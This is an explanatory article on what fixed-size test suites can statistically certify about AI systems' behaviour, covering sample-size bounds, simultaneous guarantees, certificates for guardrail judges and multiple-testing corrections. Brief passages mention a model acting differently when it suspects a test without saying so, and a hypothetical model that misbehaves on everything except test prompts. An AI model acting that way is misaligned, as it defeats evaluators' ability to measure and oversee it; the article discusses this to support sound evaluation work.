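# What a fixed-size test suite can certify about many behaviours of an AI system

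## What it would mean for a test suite to cover a system's behaviour

Developers, governments and outside auditors judge an AI system largely by testing it. They give the system a fixed set of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand questions or tasks, score its responses and report the scores as percentages. The people who rely on these scores want to know about everything the system will do for its users, which includes far more cases, most of them in the future. Pollsters and drug regulators have long faced the same problem, and much of the mathematics that AI evaluators use comes from them.

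### Suites, items and properties

An evaluation suite is a fixed, finite set of test items with rules for scoring a system's responses. Each item is a prompt, a task or a scenario. Terminology varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls one attempt at an item a "trial", a set of items an "evaluation" and a set of evaluations a "testing run". It notes that others call a single set of items a "benchmark" and the whole activity an "evaluation".

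A property is a yes-or-no feature of a response that a grader scores, such as "contains a false citation". Its rate is the share of cases that show it. The target population is all the situations someone wants to make a claim about, together with how often each occurs. So two companies whose users ask the same kinds of question in different proportions have different target populations, and the same assistant can have a different false-citation rate in each.

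Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose assistant. Its test suite has 10,000 prompts that a user might send, and the company scores every answer for 100 properties, such as a false citation, a refusal of a harmless request, a drug dose without a warning, or a reply in the wrong language. If 230 answers contain a false citation, the measured rate is 2.3%. The target population is every prompt that users will send in the first year. The company cannot look up the rate for those prompts because they do not exist yet.

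### Three claims under one word

When the company states that its suite "covers" the assistant's behaviour, it may be making any of three claims.

Coverage may mean topic coverage, where every topic on a list has at least one item in the suite. It may also mean property coverage, where every answer has a score for each of the 100 listed properties. A reader can check either claim by looking at the suite and the table of scores, without using statistics.

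The remaining possibility is that the measured rates hold, within some margin, in the target population. This is an inference from cases the company has seen to cases it has not. A coverage guarantee is a claim of this kind with a stated margin and a stated probability of being wrong. An example is "the false-citation rate in use is within 1.4 percentage points of 2.3%, by a procedure that is wrong at most one time in twenty".

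*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction. NIST's accompanying summary, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, most published evaluations treat the score as deterministic and print it without an error bar.

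A test suite can cover every topic and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often a system fails. Suppose legal questions make up 2% of real use but 20% of the suite, because the company wanted to examine them closely. Suppose also that the assistant invents citations in 10% of legal answers and 1% of all others. It will then invent citations in 2.8% of answers on the suite, but in just under 1.2% of answers in real use. The company can correct the estimate by weighting each topic's rate by that topic's share of real use, provided it knows the shares.

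### What people mean by a representative sample

A suite that supports such an inference is usually called "representative", but the word's meaning varies. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers in 1979 and 1980 on what authors mean by it. *Statistics and language* counts nine definitions across the series. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) works from the six definitions in the earliest papers. Four of those definitions are relevant to test suites.

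A representative sample may be a miniature, with every subgroup present in the same proportion as in the population. It may be a sample that no selective force has shaped, so that nothing about a case made its inclusion more or less likely. It may offer coverage, in the sense of holding at least one case from each relevant part of the population, with no promise about proportions. Or its members may be typical: average or ideal specimens of their groups. (Kruskal and Mosteller also found authors who called a sample representative with no argument at all, as a form of praise.)

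AI researchers have mostly meant coverage, the meaning that carries no information about rates. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in the 2021 datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Sixty-six appealed to coverage, 41 to the absence of selective forces, 15 to the miniature and 14 to typicality, with some papers using several notions at once. The survey predates today's assistants and includes training data as well as tests, so it is better evidence of how researchers talk than of what current suites are like.

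The miniature is flawed for the company's purpose because a sample can be made to match the population only on the variables someone thought to match. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that matching on every variable is analytically impossible, since the sample would also have to match on all combinations of variables. They trace the solution to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who applied the word "representative" to the method of drawing a sample rather than to the sample itself.

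Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, quotes Neyman's definition of a representative method. A method is representative if it lets the statistician attach an interval to every possible sample, such that the intervals miss the true value no more often than a rate fixed in advance, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". This is effectively a coverage guarantee, and it depends on how the 10,000 prompts were chosen, not on whether they look like the population.

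Zhao thinks this ideal has served social science badly because truly random samples of people are rarely available, a random draw can be unbalanced by chance, and Neyman's framework gives no guidance on judging an imperfect sample. Zhao would rather call a sample representative when it is balanced on all relevant features, however the researcher obtained it. But balance justifies an inference only under assumptions about which features matter, an objection Neyman had already raised against the purposive samplers of his day. A suite with 100 properties would require many such assumptions, since the features that predict a false citation may differ from those that predict a needless refusal. The two bounds below start from a random draw because it doesn't require knowing which features matter.

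### How many items an estimated rate needs

Let p be the unknown rate of one property, such as false citations, in the target population, n the number of test items, and p̂ the measured rate. How far can p̂ be from p?

Wassily Hoeffding answered this in 1963 for averages of independent, bounded quantities. For yes-or-no scores the argument is short. The chance that p̂ exceeds p by at least ε equals the chance that exp(sn(p̂ − p)) reaches exp(snε), for any positive number s. Markov's inequality caps the chance that a positive quantity reaches a given level at its average divided by that level. Because the items are independent, the average here is a product of n factors, one per item, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The cap is therefore exp(n(s²/8 − sε)). It is lowest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction obey the same cap, so

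P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) prints the version for scores on any bounded scale, where the exponent is divided by the square of the scale's width. To get a guarantee, set the right-hand side equal to the error probability δ that one is willing to accept and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 5 points (ε = 0.05) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 3.689/0.005, which rounds up to 738 items.

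| Margin | Items at 95% confidence | Items at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 265 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 6,623 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of test items needed by less than half, because that number depends only logarithmically on δ, while halving the margin quadruples it. The size of the target population has no effect, so a suite for a billion prompts need be no larger than one for a million. With all 10,000 items, the company gets a margin of 1.36 points at 95% confidence.

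Hoeffding's bound is also pessimistic. It holds for every rate and sample size, but only by assuming the worst case, a rate near 50%, where yes-or-no scores vary most. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the ordinary interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate p̂, with the standard error equal to √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 230 false citations in 10,000 answers, that gives 2.3% plus or minus 0.3 points, which is several times narrower than Hoeffding's interval. But the ordinary interval is an approximation, and it is reliable only when the suite finds a fair number of failures. If the suite finds none, the standard error is zero, which would imply that the company knows the rate exactly.

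### How much a clean result proves

When a column has no failures, we calculate the upper limit on the true failure rate separately. If that rate is p and the n items are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for early trials of a therapy. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

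To show that the rate is below 1%, the company needs 0.99ⁿ to be 5% or less, which first happens at n = 299. So 299 items are enough if the system passes all of them. If it fails one, the company needs 473 items in total. Passing all 10,000 items in the full suite would show that the rate is below about 0.03%, or one in 3,300.

Drug safety relies on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its regulatory use, which is to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against reading "zero events detected" as "does not happen", and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for events as well as how many patients they studied. A 95% confidence level means that an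 assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test less than one time in twenty, not that the assistant has a 95% probability of being safe.

### What both bounds assume

Both calculations rest on four assumptions, and a larger suite repairs none of them.

The items must be a random draw from the target population. Miller assumes this by treating the questions as drawn from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. The best-known example of what can go wrong without a random sample is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. As Zhao recounts, the magazine contacted more than 10 million people, received 2.4 million replies and predicted 43% for Franklin Roosevelt, who won 62%. If the replies had been a random sample of voters, Hoeffding's margin would have been under a tenth of a point, but the error was 19 points. The textbook *Bit by Bit* describes one part of the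 problem as a gap between the target population (voters) and the frame population (people on the magazine's lists, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations). Some historians put more blame on nonresponse. An evaluator who samples from last year's chat logs also has a frame population, which may differ from the target population. Whether benchmark writers sample from actual use at all is a separate empirical question.

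The trials must be independent. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions together. Miller accounted for this and found a standard error about three times as large as the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. DROP's effective sample size is therefore roughly 1,000, meaning that it gives about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. Asking the same question many times helps only to a limited extent. In Miller's worked case, with yes-or-no scores and difficulty spread evenly from easy to hard, unlimited repetition removes at most two-thirds of the variance, so 1,000 repeated prompts would never give more information than 3,000 prompts asked once each.

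The scoring must be correct. If the grader catches only half of the false citations, 299 clean marks show that the true rate is below 2%, not below 1% as the company thinks. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of sound answers, a flawless assistant will appear to fail 2% of the time, and testing ten million items would only measure that wrong figure more precisely. Language models now often do the grading, and the International Network wants evaluators to check their scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

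The last assumption is that the assistant responds to an item in the suite as it would to the same prompt in use. Ordinary engineering can break this assumption. The International Network mentions providers serving degraded models, such as ones compressed to save computation. It also notes that a model may behave differently when cues in the prompt suggest a test, and that its output may not mention that it suspects one.

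Researchers disagree about what a fixed suite can certify because they differ on which of these four assumptions an evaluator can meet, and on what the evaluator can still claim when one of them fails. They seldom dispute the two formulas.

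## How one random sample can measure many named properties at once

The company in the running example has 100 rates to report, but Hoeffding's bound covers only one at a time. Each margin of 1.36 points can fail one time in twenty, so a table of 100 rates could contain five wrong entries on average, and readers couldn't tell which. The company needs a simultaneous guarantee, which holds for every property on the list at once. Learning theorists, who study when results on a sample carry over to unseen cases, have known for decades how large a random sample this requires. The size grows only with the logarithm of the number of properties, so a list of 10,000 needs about 3.5 times as many items as a single property.

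Learning theorists usually write about how often prediction rules err. The same mathematics applies to properties, because a property, like an error, is either present or absent in each case. *Learnability and VC Dimension*, a set of MIT lecture notes, defines a sample as ε-representative when the measured error of every rule in a given family is within ε of its true error. In this sense, a suite can be representative for one list of properties and not for another.

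### From one property to a list

Call it a miss when a measured rate differs from the true rate by ε or more. Hoeffding's bound caps the chance of a miss at 2 exp(−2nε²) for each property separately. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For k properties scored on the same n items, this gives

P(at least one miss) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²).

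Solving for n as before gives the sample size for a simultaneous guarantee with error probability δ:

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

For 100 properties, a 5-point margin and 95% confidence, the numerator is ln 4,000, or 8.294, and the denominator is 0.005. The result rounds up to 1,659 items.

| Properties named in advance | Items for a 5-point margin | Margin from 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 1.4 points |
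| 100 | 1,659 | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 2,580 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 3.0 points |

The number of items needed grows slowly with the length of the list because the chance of a miss falls exponentially as items are added. At a 5-point margin, each extra item multiplies the cap on that chance by about 0.995, so 461 extra items reduce the cap tenfold, enough to cover a list ten times as long. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with the same two steps.

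The properties can be correlated, as long as the items are still independent of one another. For example, an answer with a false citation may well contain a wrong date too. The union bound holds however strong the correlation is, but it is exact only if no two misses ever happen on the same sample. When misses tend to coincide, as they do for closely related properties, the true chance of error is lower than the bound, and the company has tested more items than it needed.

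"Named in advance" means that the company fixes the list before it looks at the scores. If it notices an odd pattern in the answers and then defines a property to match, k is no longer the number of properties it might have reported. Repeated use of a suite raises the same kind of problem. The guarantee also doesn't cover properties nobody listed. Turning the 100 rates into 100 pass-or-fail verdicts also requires deciding which errors to control.

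*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the sizes of several real test suites. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,257 items. If those items were a random draw from some target population, they could measure 100 properties at once with a margin of 1.8 percentage points. On the same assumption, the margin would be 9 points for the listed version of SWE-bench, which has 500 tasks for software-engineering agents, and 22 points for Terminal-Bench, which has 89 system-administration tasks. Suites of long agent tasks are therefore too small for a useful simultaneous guarantee of this kind, even if their tasks are a random draw.

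### Shared items and dedicated items

All these figures assume that the company scores every answer for every property. Its 10,000 answers then yield a million scores, and each of the 100 rates is estimated from all 10,000 answers. The number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of properties, but the grading work grows in direct proportion to the number of properties. Scoring 10,000 answers for a million properties would require ten billion scores. Automated graders make long lists practical, but each grader can make its own kinds of errors.

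Suppose instead that each property needs its own test items. If the company divides its 10,000 items into 100 groups of 100, the simultaneous margin becomes √(8.294/200), or about 20 points. A measured rate of 30% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 50%. To bring the margin back to 5 points, the company would need 1,659 items per property, or 165,900 in all. The total number of items needed now grows slightly faster than the number of properties.

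The two designs can produce the same formula, so a reader needs to check whether n is the total number of examples or the number per property. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models to individual people's preferences, derives a margin of √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) for M reference preferences. In that proof, each reference preference has its own distribution of examples, so n is the number of examples per preference.

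Several properties can share the same test items when every answer either has or lacks each property. Tone and format meet this condition, because a grader can mark any answer as condescending or as ignoring a requested layout. So do many kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have checked a source when the assistant did not. Conduct in a particular kind of situation does not meet this condition, because most items do not present that situation.

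Suppose one prompt in 500 comes from someone describing a medical emergency, and the company wants to know how often the assistant fails to recommend urgent help. A random suite of 10,000 prompts will contain about 20 such cases. With 100 properties on the list, the margin for a rate based on 20 cases is 46 points. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* gives the general rule that, when results are broken down by condition, the margin that holds for all conditions at once depends on the condition with the fewest observations. A 5-point margin would require 1,659 emergencies, and a random suite would need about 830,000 prompts to include that many.

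Redefining the property doesn't help. The company could score every answer for "the user describes an emergency and the assistant fails to recommend urgent help", which would let this property share items with the others and reduce the margin to 2 points. But this combined rate can't exceed 0.2% even if the assistant fails in every emergency, so a 2-point margin is too wide to show how often it fails in them. The practical alternative is to collect emergency prompts separately, which requires dedicated items and a way to draw them at random from real emergencies.

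Many properties fall in between. If a fifth of answers contain citations, the share of those answers with a false citation is estimated from about 2,000 items, and its simultaneous margin is 4.6 points. The share of all answers with a false citation is still estimated from all 10,000.

### Narrower margins for low rates

A margin of 2 percentage points is of little use for a property whose rate is half a percent. But the union bound works with any one-property bound, so the company can replace Hoeffding's with one better suited to low rates. It only has to divide the allowed 5% chance of error among the 100 properties, at 0.05% each.

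For yes-or-no scores, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact upper limit on a property's rate. *COIN* (2025) uses it, with Hoeffding's limit as an alternative, to cap the failure rate of question-answering systems that answer selectively. When a property never appears in the suite, the exact limit follows from the same calculation as the rule of three, with 0.0005 in place of 0.05 for a list of 100 properties. If none of the 100 appears, 757 items are enough to conclude that every rate is below 1%, compared with 299 items for a single property. With 10,000 items, the limit for a property that never appears is about 0.08% if it is one of 100, and 0.03% if it is tested alone.

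Other bounds use the variance seen in the sample, which is small when failures are uncommon. For a measured false-citation rate of 2.3%, Maurer and Pontil's variance-based bound puts the upper limit 0.8 points above the measured rate, compared with 2.0 points for Hoeffding's. With 100 properties and 10,000 items, about 0.2 points of that margin is a fixed penalty. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that this penalty can make the variance-based bound looser than Hoeffding's at moderate sample sizes. This happens in the dedicated design, where two failures among a property's 100 items give a variance-based margin of about 25 points, compared with Hoeffding's 20.

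### Lists with no end

Some natural families of properties are infinite. Suppose a grader scores every answer for rudeness on a continuous scale, and the company has not decided what score is too high, so it wants to know the share of answers above each possible limit. The union bound seems to fail here, since k is infinite and so is ln k.

Checking a finite list of limits is enough to cover all the limits between them. Suppose 99 limits are placed so that the true share of answers above them is 99%, 98% and so on down to 1%. The union bound applies to these limits even though the company does not know where they lie. With 2,589 items, the measured shares at all 99 are within 4 points of the truth. Both the true share and the measured share can only fall as the limit rises, and the true shares at neighbouring limits differ by 1 point. The measured share at any of the infinitely many limits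 between two neighbours is therefore within 5 points of the truth. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem of 1933 says that this works for any distribution, given enough data. Alon and colleagues treat it as the classical example of uniform convergence, which means accuracy across a whole family at once.

In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found what makes it possible to measure an infinite family of properties with one random sample. A family of properties shatters a set of answers if, for every subset of those answers, some property in the family holds for all the answers in the subset and none of the others in the set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

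The family "longer than t words" has one property for every t. A single answer of 200 words is shattered, because t = 100 selects it and t = 300 does not. A pair of answers of 100 and 300 words is not shattered, because no t selects only the shorter one. The same problem arises for any two answers, so the dimension is 1. For the family "between s and t words", the dimension is 2, because no interval can include the shortest and longest of three answers and leave out the middle one.

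Krishnamurthy (2017) shows in *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that the family of all upright rectangles in two dimensions has dimension 4. It can't be higher because, given any five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must also contain the fifth. An evaluator might use this family for properties such as "between s and t words long, with a rudeness score between a and b". Krishnamurthy also notes that a finite list of k properties has a dimension of at most log₂ k, since shattering d answers takes 2^d different properties. The company's list of 100 properties therefore has a dimension of at most 6.

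The dimension matters because it limits how many different patterns of scores the properties can produce on the sampled answers. Only these patterns affect the measured rates, so two length limits that divide the sample in the same way count as one property. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns on n answers, but a family of dimension d produces at most about (en/d)^d of them once n is larger than d. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, that is under 200 million, while 2^10,000 has 3,011 digits. The proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, which stands in for the population, and applies the union bound to the patterns that appear on the two together.

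Later work refined the count. Alon and colleagues give the best possible result for the worst case, a sample size of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

So d replaces ln k, and the number of items grows in proportion to d. "Of order" leaves out a constant that matters a great deal when planning a suite. In a lecture, Krishnamurthy proves a version with explicit constants, which for 10,000 items at 95% confidence gives a margin of about 6 points when d = 1 and about 14.5 when d = 10. The grid argument above, with 999 limits instead of 99, gives a margin of 2.4 points for rudeness scores on the same 10,000 items. General theorems like this are more useful for identifying which families one sample can handle than for setting the size of a suite.

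VC dimension applies only to yes-or-no properties. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) calls it inadequate for language models that output probabilities, and uses a related measure, the fat-shattering dimension. Under this measure, a set of answers counts as shattered only if the scores differ from their thresholds by at least a chosen gap γ. Alon and colleagues prove that a sample of the same order as before then gives an error of at most γ + ε. Earlier results had either a multiple of γ in the error bound or extra logarithmic factors in the sample size.

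### Families that no sample can measure

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that finite dimension is necessary as well as sufficient for a simultaneous guarantee. If a family shatters arbitrarily large sets, its dimension is infinite, and no sample size gives that guarantee for every target population.

One such family contains, for every possible list of prompts, the property "this answer responds to a prompt that is not on the list". Whatever suite the company draws, the family includes the property whose list is that suite. This property has a measured rate of zero, but its true rate is close to 100% if users rarely send exactly those prompts. A larger suite does not help, because the family also includes a property for that suite. The example is artificial, but a guarantee for all conceivable properties would also have to rule out "behaves badly on everything except the test prompts",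 which has the same form.

Limiting the length of a description removes the difficulty. There are 27^100 strings of 100 characters made up of lower-case letters and spaces. The natural logarithm of that number is about 330, so if someone decides beforehand which property, if any, each string describes, roughly 66,700 items would be enough to measure every property on the list to within 5 points. Each further character requires another 659 items. Nobody would score every property, but the guarantee would hold for any that someone did score.

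### Certificates for automated judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use this accounting in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* to certify guardrail models, which are language models that label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. They fine-tune a guardrail model on labelled examples and then use the same examples to certify its error rate. Hoeffding's bound for one property does not apply, because training selected the model for doing well on those examples. The bound has to cover every model that training might have produced.

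There are too many possible judges to give each an equal share of δ, the permitted chance that the bound fails, so Lamb and colleagues divide it unequally. A judge whose fine-tuning takes b bits to write down gets a fraction of roughly 2^(−b), and the shares add up to at most δ. In the simplest version of the bound, a b-bit judge's true error exceeds its measured error by at most √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), where n is the number of examples. They use a tighter version, but the simple one accounts for most of their results. For an 80-bit description, it gives a margin of about 19 percentage points with 792 examples and 1 point with 300,000.

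Ordinary fine-tuning is far too long to describe. The standard low-cost method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights, and on the largest benchmark its descriptions ran from 0.8 million to 28 million bits. The certificate was then that the judge errs at most 100% of the time. Lamb and colleagues shortened the description to as little as 80 bits of weights and scaling data by training very few numbers and storing them coarsely. On the largest benchmark this raised the judges' test error by 2.1 to 6.7 points over LoRA. For five guardrail models, their shortest method gave these results at 95% confidence:

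| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Certified error, at most | Error on separate test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36–40% | 14–20% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26–31% | 13–20% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 18–32% | 14–28% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 17–23% | 16–21% |

The certificates on BeaverTails are close to the measured error, and those on Egida are about twice as high or more. Even with the best certificate, the judge may be wrong about one case in six. The certified figure is an overall error rate that counts missed harms and false alarms together, so a judge could meet it and still miss most unsafe responses if those are uncommon. It also assumes that the human labels are correct.

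Each certificate applies to one source of text, which consists of the model that writes the responses, its system prompt, its sampling settings and the mix of prompts. If a change to any of these alters the distribution of cases, someone must recompute the certificate on a labelled sample from the new source. The BeaverTails responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, so that certificate does not apply to a judge that monitors a current assistant. The Egida responses came from a mixture of ten models, and that certificate does not apply to any one of the ten alone. A certificate can cover jailbreak attempts if they occur in the sample as they will in use.

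The underlying guardrail model must also be independent of the labelled sample. If its developer had trained it on the benchmark, the 80 bits would not describe everything the judge had learned from those examples. Lamb and colleagues are not aware of any such overlap. Choosing the best of several configurations on the same sample is allowed and adds only a few bits to the description. Recording a choice among a thousand takes 10 bits, which is the same logarithmic term that appears in the union bound.

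An evaluator with a finished judge and some fresh labelled examples does not need most of this. The judge is then a single property named in advance, and 600 examples are enough to show that its true error is no more than 5 points above its measured error. Lamb and colleagues found that, on the two small benchmarks, bounds from held-out data became tighter than their certificates once they held out about 10% of the examples, which is roughly 80 on Egida. Their method is most useful when labels are so scarce that a developer cannot hold back even that many from training.

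## Controlling error when many properties each receive a verdict

A release decision usually needs verdicts as well as rates. Suppose the company tests each of its 100 properties against a maximum acceptable rate of 1%. Some verdicts will be wrong by chance. How strictly the company must guard against wrong verdicts depends on whether it plans to publish a list of properties that have a problem, a list of properties that it certifies as safe, or a single statement that all 100 are safe.

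### The claim determines the correction

Suppose the company wants a list of problems and uses a test that wrongly flags an acceptable property 5% of the time. If all 100 properties are acceptable, the company should still expect five false flags. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Correlation between the properties usually lowers that chance, but the expected number is still five.

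Statisticians call the probability of at least one false verdict the family-wise error rate. The company could hold it at 5% by testing each property at 0.05%, but it would overlook most real problems. A problem that a test at 5% would catch 80% of the time has only a 21% chance of being caught at 0.05%. This is a poor choice if engineers will investigate every flag anyway, because a false flag takes them some hours to investigate, while a missed problem reaches users.

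The usual target for such a list is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false flags among the flags issued. Holding it at 10% means that, averaged over many audits, at most a tenth of a list is false. If new prompts are easy to get, the company can instead skip the correction and retest every flagged property on a fresh sample. Retesting five false flags at the 1% level would leave 0.05 false flags on average.

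In a list of certified properties, a false certificate does more harm than a missing one, because a customer may rely on any single entry. A certificate is false if the property's true failure rate is 1% or more. A false discovery rate of 5% would allow four or five false certificates in a list of 90, so the family-wise error rate is the right target. Correcting for 100 properties raises the number of answers each property needs, if all are clean, from 299 to 757. On the full suite of 10,000 prompts, a property can pass with up to 83 failures if it is tested alone, or up to 68 if it is one of 100.

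The company can state that all 100 properties are safe without correcting for multiple tests, provided that it does so only when every property passes its own test at the 5% level. If the statement is false, at least one property is unsafe, and that property passes its test at most 5% of the time. Since the company makes the statement only if the other 99 properties pass too, its chance of making a false statement is also at most 5%. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. It supports only the statement about all 100 properties, so if 97 pass, the company cannot use the uncorrected tests to certify those 97.

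Good systems can fail too. If each test passes with probability 0.9, independently, all 100 pass about 3 times in 100,000. With 299 items and no failures allowed, a property has a 90% chance of passing only if its true failure rate is about 0.035%, nearly 30 times below the limit. A larger suite helps a great deal. With 10,000 items and up to 83 failures allowed, an assistant whose true failure rates are all 0.5% would pass all 100 tests more than 99.9% of the time.

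### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The standard procedures all start from p-values. When the company tests for problems, a property's p-value is the chance of measuring a rate at least as high as the one observed if the true rate were exactly at the limit. A small p-value is evidence of a problem. The table shows six invented p-values in ascending order, with the threshold each procedure applies at the 5% level.

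| Property | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False citation | 0.002 | 0.0083 (flag) | 0.0083 (flag) | 0.0083 (flag) |
| Missing dose warning | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 (flag) | 0.0167 (flag) |
| Needless refusal | 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 (flag) |
| Wrong date | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 (flag) |
| Condescending tone | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
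| Wrong language | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, the company would flag five of the six properties. Bonferroni's procedure divides 5% by the number of properties and compares every p-value with the result. It controls the family-wise error rate by the union bound, and here it flags only one property, false citations.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, controls the same error rate and flags at least as many properties. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, flagging properties until a p-value exceeds its threshold. In the table it stops at needless refusal. To see why it controls the error rate, suppose h of the properties are acceptable. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least h properties remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/h. A false flag therefore requires one of the h acceptable properties to have a p-value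 of 0.05/h or less. By the union bound, the chance of this is at most 5%, however the properties are correlated. If the company wants only verdicts, it has no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni's procedure to Holm's. The practical advantage of Bonferroni's is that it also gives simple intervals.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 procedure controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/6 and flags the k properties with the smallest p-values. In the table, k is 4, so the procedure flags needless refusal even though that property's p-value, 0.028, is above the threshold in its row.

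If every property is acceptable, any flag makes the share of false flags 100%, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure would then issue a flag in at most 5% of audits. As real problems accumulate, the procedure flags properties on weaker evidence, which leaves it open to manipulation. If the company added four properties that were certain to fail, with p-values of 0.0001, condescending tone would move to rank 9 of 10, where the threshold is 0.045, and the procedure would flag it even though the evidence about it had not changed. The procedure's guarantee on the false discovery rate also requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular way, whereas Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures work under any dependence.

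### Using the correlation between properties

Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures allow for the worst possible dependence between properties. The company can do better by measuring the dependence in its own data. It draws 10,000 answers with replacement from its original 10,000, keeping all 100 scores of each answer together. For each property, it computes how many standard errors the new rate is from the original, then records the largest of the 100 deviations. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times. For all 100 properties, it uses as the threshold the value that the largest deviation exceeds in 5% of the repetitions. This is a form of the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much a result varies by chance.

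For 100 properties, Bonferroni's threshold is 3.48 standard errors in either direction. If the properties were all copies of one another, the bootstrap threshold would be 1.96, as for a single property, and the company would need only about a third as many items for the same margin. For real lists, the bootstrap threshold falls between these two values. The Romano–Wolf procedure combines bootstrap resampling with Holm's stepwise approach, recalculating the threshold for the remaining properties after each round of flags.

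Resampling needs a sample large enough to represent the population, so it is least reliable on small suites. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this with simulated evaluations of 15 to 100 items. The scores were pass-or-fail, continuous or on a five-point scale, and the simulations included difficult cases such as pass rates near 0% or 100% and scores clustered at one end. Bootstrap confidence intervals were too narrow in almost all conditions. For differences between two models on pass-or-fail items, no bootstrap interval reached its stated coverage, even at 100 items.

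The Romano–Wolf procedure did well as a correction for p-values, but Arawjo recommends it only for at least 30 items because it is unstable with fewer. The alternative for comparing several models is Shaffer's procedure, which improves on Holm's by using the logical relations between comparisons. With three models, for example, if A and B differ, C can equal at most one of them. Shaffer's procedure therefore tests the next pair at 5%, whereas Holm's tests it at 2.5%. For a set of intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which for 100 intervals allows each an error rate of 0.0513%, compared with Bonferroni's 0.05%. The study's software package, *evalstats*, makes these choices automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

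None of these corrections protects against a biased grader. Arawjo found that tests on uncorrected scores from a language-model judge produced too many false positives. On five-point scales, the risk was highest when the agreement score between judge and humans was 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers conventionally call almost perfect. To address this, people label a random subset of items, and the package uses their labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it in every test.

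### Auditing overlapping subgroups

An assistant can work badly for one group of users even when its average score is good. The company may therefore want a verdict on one property, such as false citations, for every combination of topic, language and user age. These groups overlap, and some are very small. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method for this that later work has built on. The method needs only a held-out sample of the model's outputs with the correct answers. For each group, it estimates the disparity, which is the group's average score minus a target such as the average for everyone.

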